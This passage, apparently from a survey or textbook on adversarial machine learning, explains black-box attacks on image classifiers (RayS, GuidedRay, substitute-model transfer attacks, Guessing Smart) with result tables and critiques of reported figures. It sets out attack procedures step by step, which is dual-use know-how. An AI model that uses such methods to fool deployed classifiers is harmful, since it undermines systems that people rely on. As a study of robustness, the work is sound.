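For an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can avoid estimating the normal. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only directions in which every input coordinate moves up or down by the same amount, looking for the pattern of signs that changes the label at the shortest distance.

RayS starts by raising every input. It then reverses the signs of the whole image, of each half, of each quarter, and so on down to single inputs, keeping every reversal that shortens the distance. Most reversals need only one query. If the best distance so far is 0.10, the attack tests the new pattern at 0.10 and discards it if the label is still correct. If the label is wrong, the attack runs a binary search below 0.10. With enough queries, RayS reaches a pattern that no single reversal can improve.

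| Data, network and ℓ∞ budget | RayS: success | Mean queries | Median | HopSkipJump: success | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 100% | 107 | 47 | 91.2% | 162 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 99.8% | 793 | 344 | 99.7% | 1,022 | 714 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 0.05 | 99.8% | 574 | 296 | 19.9% | 750 | 183 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3, 0.05 | 98.9% | 748 | 370 | 23.7% | 652 | 362 |

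RayS was limited to 10,000 queries, and the query counts cover only successful attacks. On ResNet-50, it needed about 8 times as many queries on average as Square Attack, which had the same limit but used scores, though the two papers used different images.

HopSkipJump's low success rate on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the results in its original paper, where the median ℓ∞ distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries. With that median, the attack should succeed on more than half the images at a budget of 0.05. The most likely explanation seems to be a difference in implementation or settings, so RayS's advantage on ImageNet may be smaller than it appears in the table.

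Chen and Gu also used RayS to check defended CIFAR-10 networks, with up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The third column shows the results for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, other loss | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
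| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

On the first two networks, RayS was slightly weaker than the attacks that used more information. On the other three, it was much stronger, and those networks turned out to be less robust than the first two. Chen and Gu attribute this to the other attacks' loss functions, which can rank one correctly classified input above another that is closer to becoming an adversarial example. RayS instead compares distances to the decision boundary, and a shorter distance is always better. This explanation fits the results for Square Attack, which uses no gradients but did about as well as the PGD version in the third column, which has the same loss.

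### Starting directions for targeted attacks

RayS can start improving only after it finds a pattern of signs that reaches the adversarial region. In an untargeted attack, raising every input value far enough usually produces some wrong label. A targeted attack needs one particular label out of a thousand, which this seldom produces, and until the search finds that label, every query returns the same uninformative answer. In *GuidedRay*'s tests (September 2026), targeted RayS failed on all 1,000 ImageNet images.

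GuidedRay takes its starting directions from a real image of the target class. It raises each input value that is higher in the target image than in the original and lowers the rest. The direction keeps only the signs of the differences, not their sizes, so it may miss the target class. In a scan of 200 distances along each direction on ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of directions taken from images of other classes.

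To get more candidate directions, GuidedRay rotates, crops or recolours the target image, or adds noise to it, and derives a new direction from each altered image. It tests each direction with one query, at the altered image's distance from the original. Once a test returns the target label, GuidedRay switches to RayS.

A search is more likely to succeed when its candidate directions are varied. On CIFAR-10, sets of 200 similar directions contained at least one that worked in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for sets of 200 varied directions. The individual directions were about equally good, since 38% of the similar ones and 40% of the varied ones reached the target class. The varied sets did better because their directions were less likely to all fail together.

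| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 but 0.2 on ImageNet. A budget of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 brightness steps, which are easy to see. On ImageNet, finding a starting direction is evidently most of the problem. With one target image, GuidedRay found a working direction for only 42.0% of images even after 10,000 queries. Using 30 target images instead of one raised its success rate within 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

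The paper reports that the one-query test accepted 47.2% of directions on ImageNet, which doesn't fit its finding that only 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at any of 200 scanned distances. The attack success rates don't depend on the 47.2% figure. On two CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training or TRADES, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images, while the competing attacks succeeded on at most 1.3%.

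### Gradients from a substitute model

An adversary can also spend its queries on building a model whose gradients it can compute. Biggio and colleagues had trained a substitute on 100 separately collected files. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, reduced the need for real data by generating most of the training inputs:

1. Collect a few examples of each class, such as ten handwritten images of each digit.
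2. Query the target model for their labels and train a substitute on them.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the label the target returned. Add a copy of the image with every pixel shifted by 0.1 in the direction of that gradient's sign.
4. Label the new images with the target model, train again, and repeat.

The shifted images lie in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, so training on them helps it learn the target's boundary. Training on images with Gaussian noise instead did not work. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the adversary can shift only a random selection of images in the later rounds, a refinement that also appears in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). Doubling the set three times and then adding 400 images in each of three more rounds requires 2,000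 labels instead of 6,400.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them. They didn't know its design. They attacked the substitute with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and submitted the resulting images to MetaMind's model. It misclassified 84.24% of them when the substitute had started from 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when it had started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples made with simpler substitutes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that only the substitute must be differentiable, so the method also works on targets without gradients, such as decision trees.

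The substitutes were not good classifiers. The one trained from trackpad digits labelled only 67% of the MNIST test images correctly. Papernot and colleagues explain transfer by similar decision boundaries and correlated gradients. The linear example suggests why a rough similarity is enough. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a substitute that gets 65% of the signs right lowers the score by the required 0.5.

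They also conclude that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but in their own results the share of examples that transferred ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures, which suggests a larger effect.

### When transfer fails

If the boundary distance in the linear example doubled to 1, the substitute would have to get 79% of the signs right. Transfer should therefore be harder against models with more distant boundaries. It should also be harder for targeted attacks, because the two models must agree on roughly where the boundary is and on which class lies across it.

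Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing Smart*, tested targeted attacks on an ImageNet network, counting an attack as successful if its perturbation had an ℓ2 norm below 25.9. PGD on a substitute model succeeded on 7% of images within 500 queries and on only 9% within 15,000. More queries hardly helped because the attack kept following the substitute's gradients, which pointed in the wrong direction. The ordinary Boundary Attack succeeded on only 1% of images within 500 queries, but on 33% within 15,000.

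To address this, they added the substitute's gradient to each random sideways step of the Boundary Attack, with a weight of at most about one half, and used the target's labels to decide which steps to keep. A poor substitute therefore slows the search but doesn't stop it. They also drew smoother noise patterns and concentrated the changes where the current image differed most from the original. Together, the three changes raised success to 85%. Smoothing the noise and concentrating the changes gave 80% without the substitute, so the substitute added only about five percentage points.

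More recent attacks also combine label-only search with a substitute model. *GuidedRay* describes Prior-OPT, a 2025 attack that uses a substitute's gradients to guide its search over directions, but excludes it from the comparison because it needs an extra model. The comparison therefore shows GuidedRay leading only among attacks without a substitute.

### What each kind of knowledge is worth

In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum compare attacks by what the adversary knows. This is a different work from the survey of colluding adversaries with the same short title. They divide the adversary's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. They selected 20 of 83 papers published since 2022 and compared the reported results where they could. The table gives average error rates under untargeted attack for undefended networks.

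| What the adversary has | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 97–100% | nearly 100% |
| Answers with scores | 98.5% | 100% |
| Answers with labels only | 99.5% | – |
| No answers, but the training data and details of the training method | 72–93% | 93% |
| No answers or training data, but other data and the training method | – | 47% |

(The fourth row excludes one ImageNet attack with a 19% error rate, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum do.) They conclude that knowledge of the data and training helps little when an adversary has the model's parameters but is crucial when the adversary relies on transfer. They also find that most transfer attacks train their substitutes with the target's own training method, an advantage the papers seldom mention.

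The table can't show how much each kind of knowledge helps an attack, because the attacks used different norms, budgets and networks. For example, the label-only result comes from an ℓ2 attack, and the score result comes from an attack that changes a limited number of pixels. The 47% comes from a single custom network. The error rates also include images that the networks misclassified without any attack, which on ImageNet were about a quarter of all images.

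Fenaux and Kerschbaum also suggest that transfer "might not be as difficult as previously thought", even against defended models. On CIFAR-10, they compare a transfer attack with white-box attacks that produced average error rates of about 42%. They give the transfer attack's average as 47.5%, but their figures for the five networks average 42.5%. More importantly, the two kinds of attack were tested on different networks. Four of the five networks in the transfer test used a defence that trains on examples made with other models, and their error rates were 41% to 52%. On the fifth, which was trained on PGD examples following Mądry and colleagues, the transfer attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.
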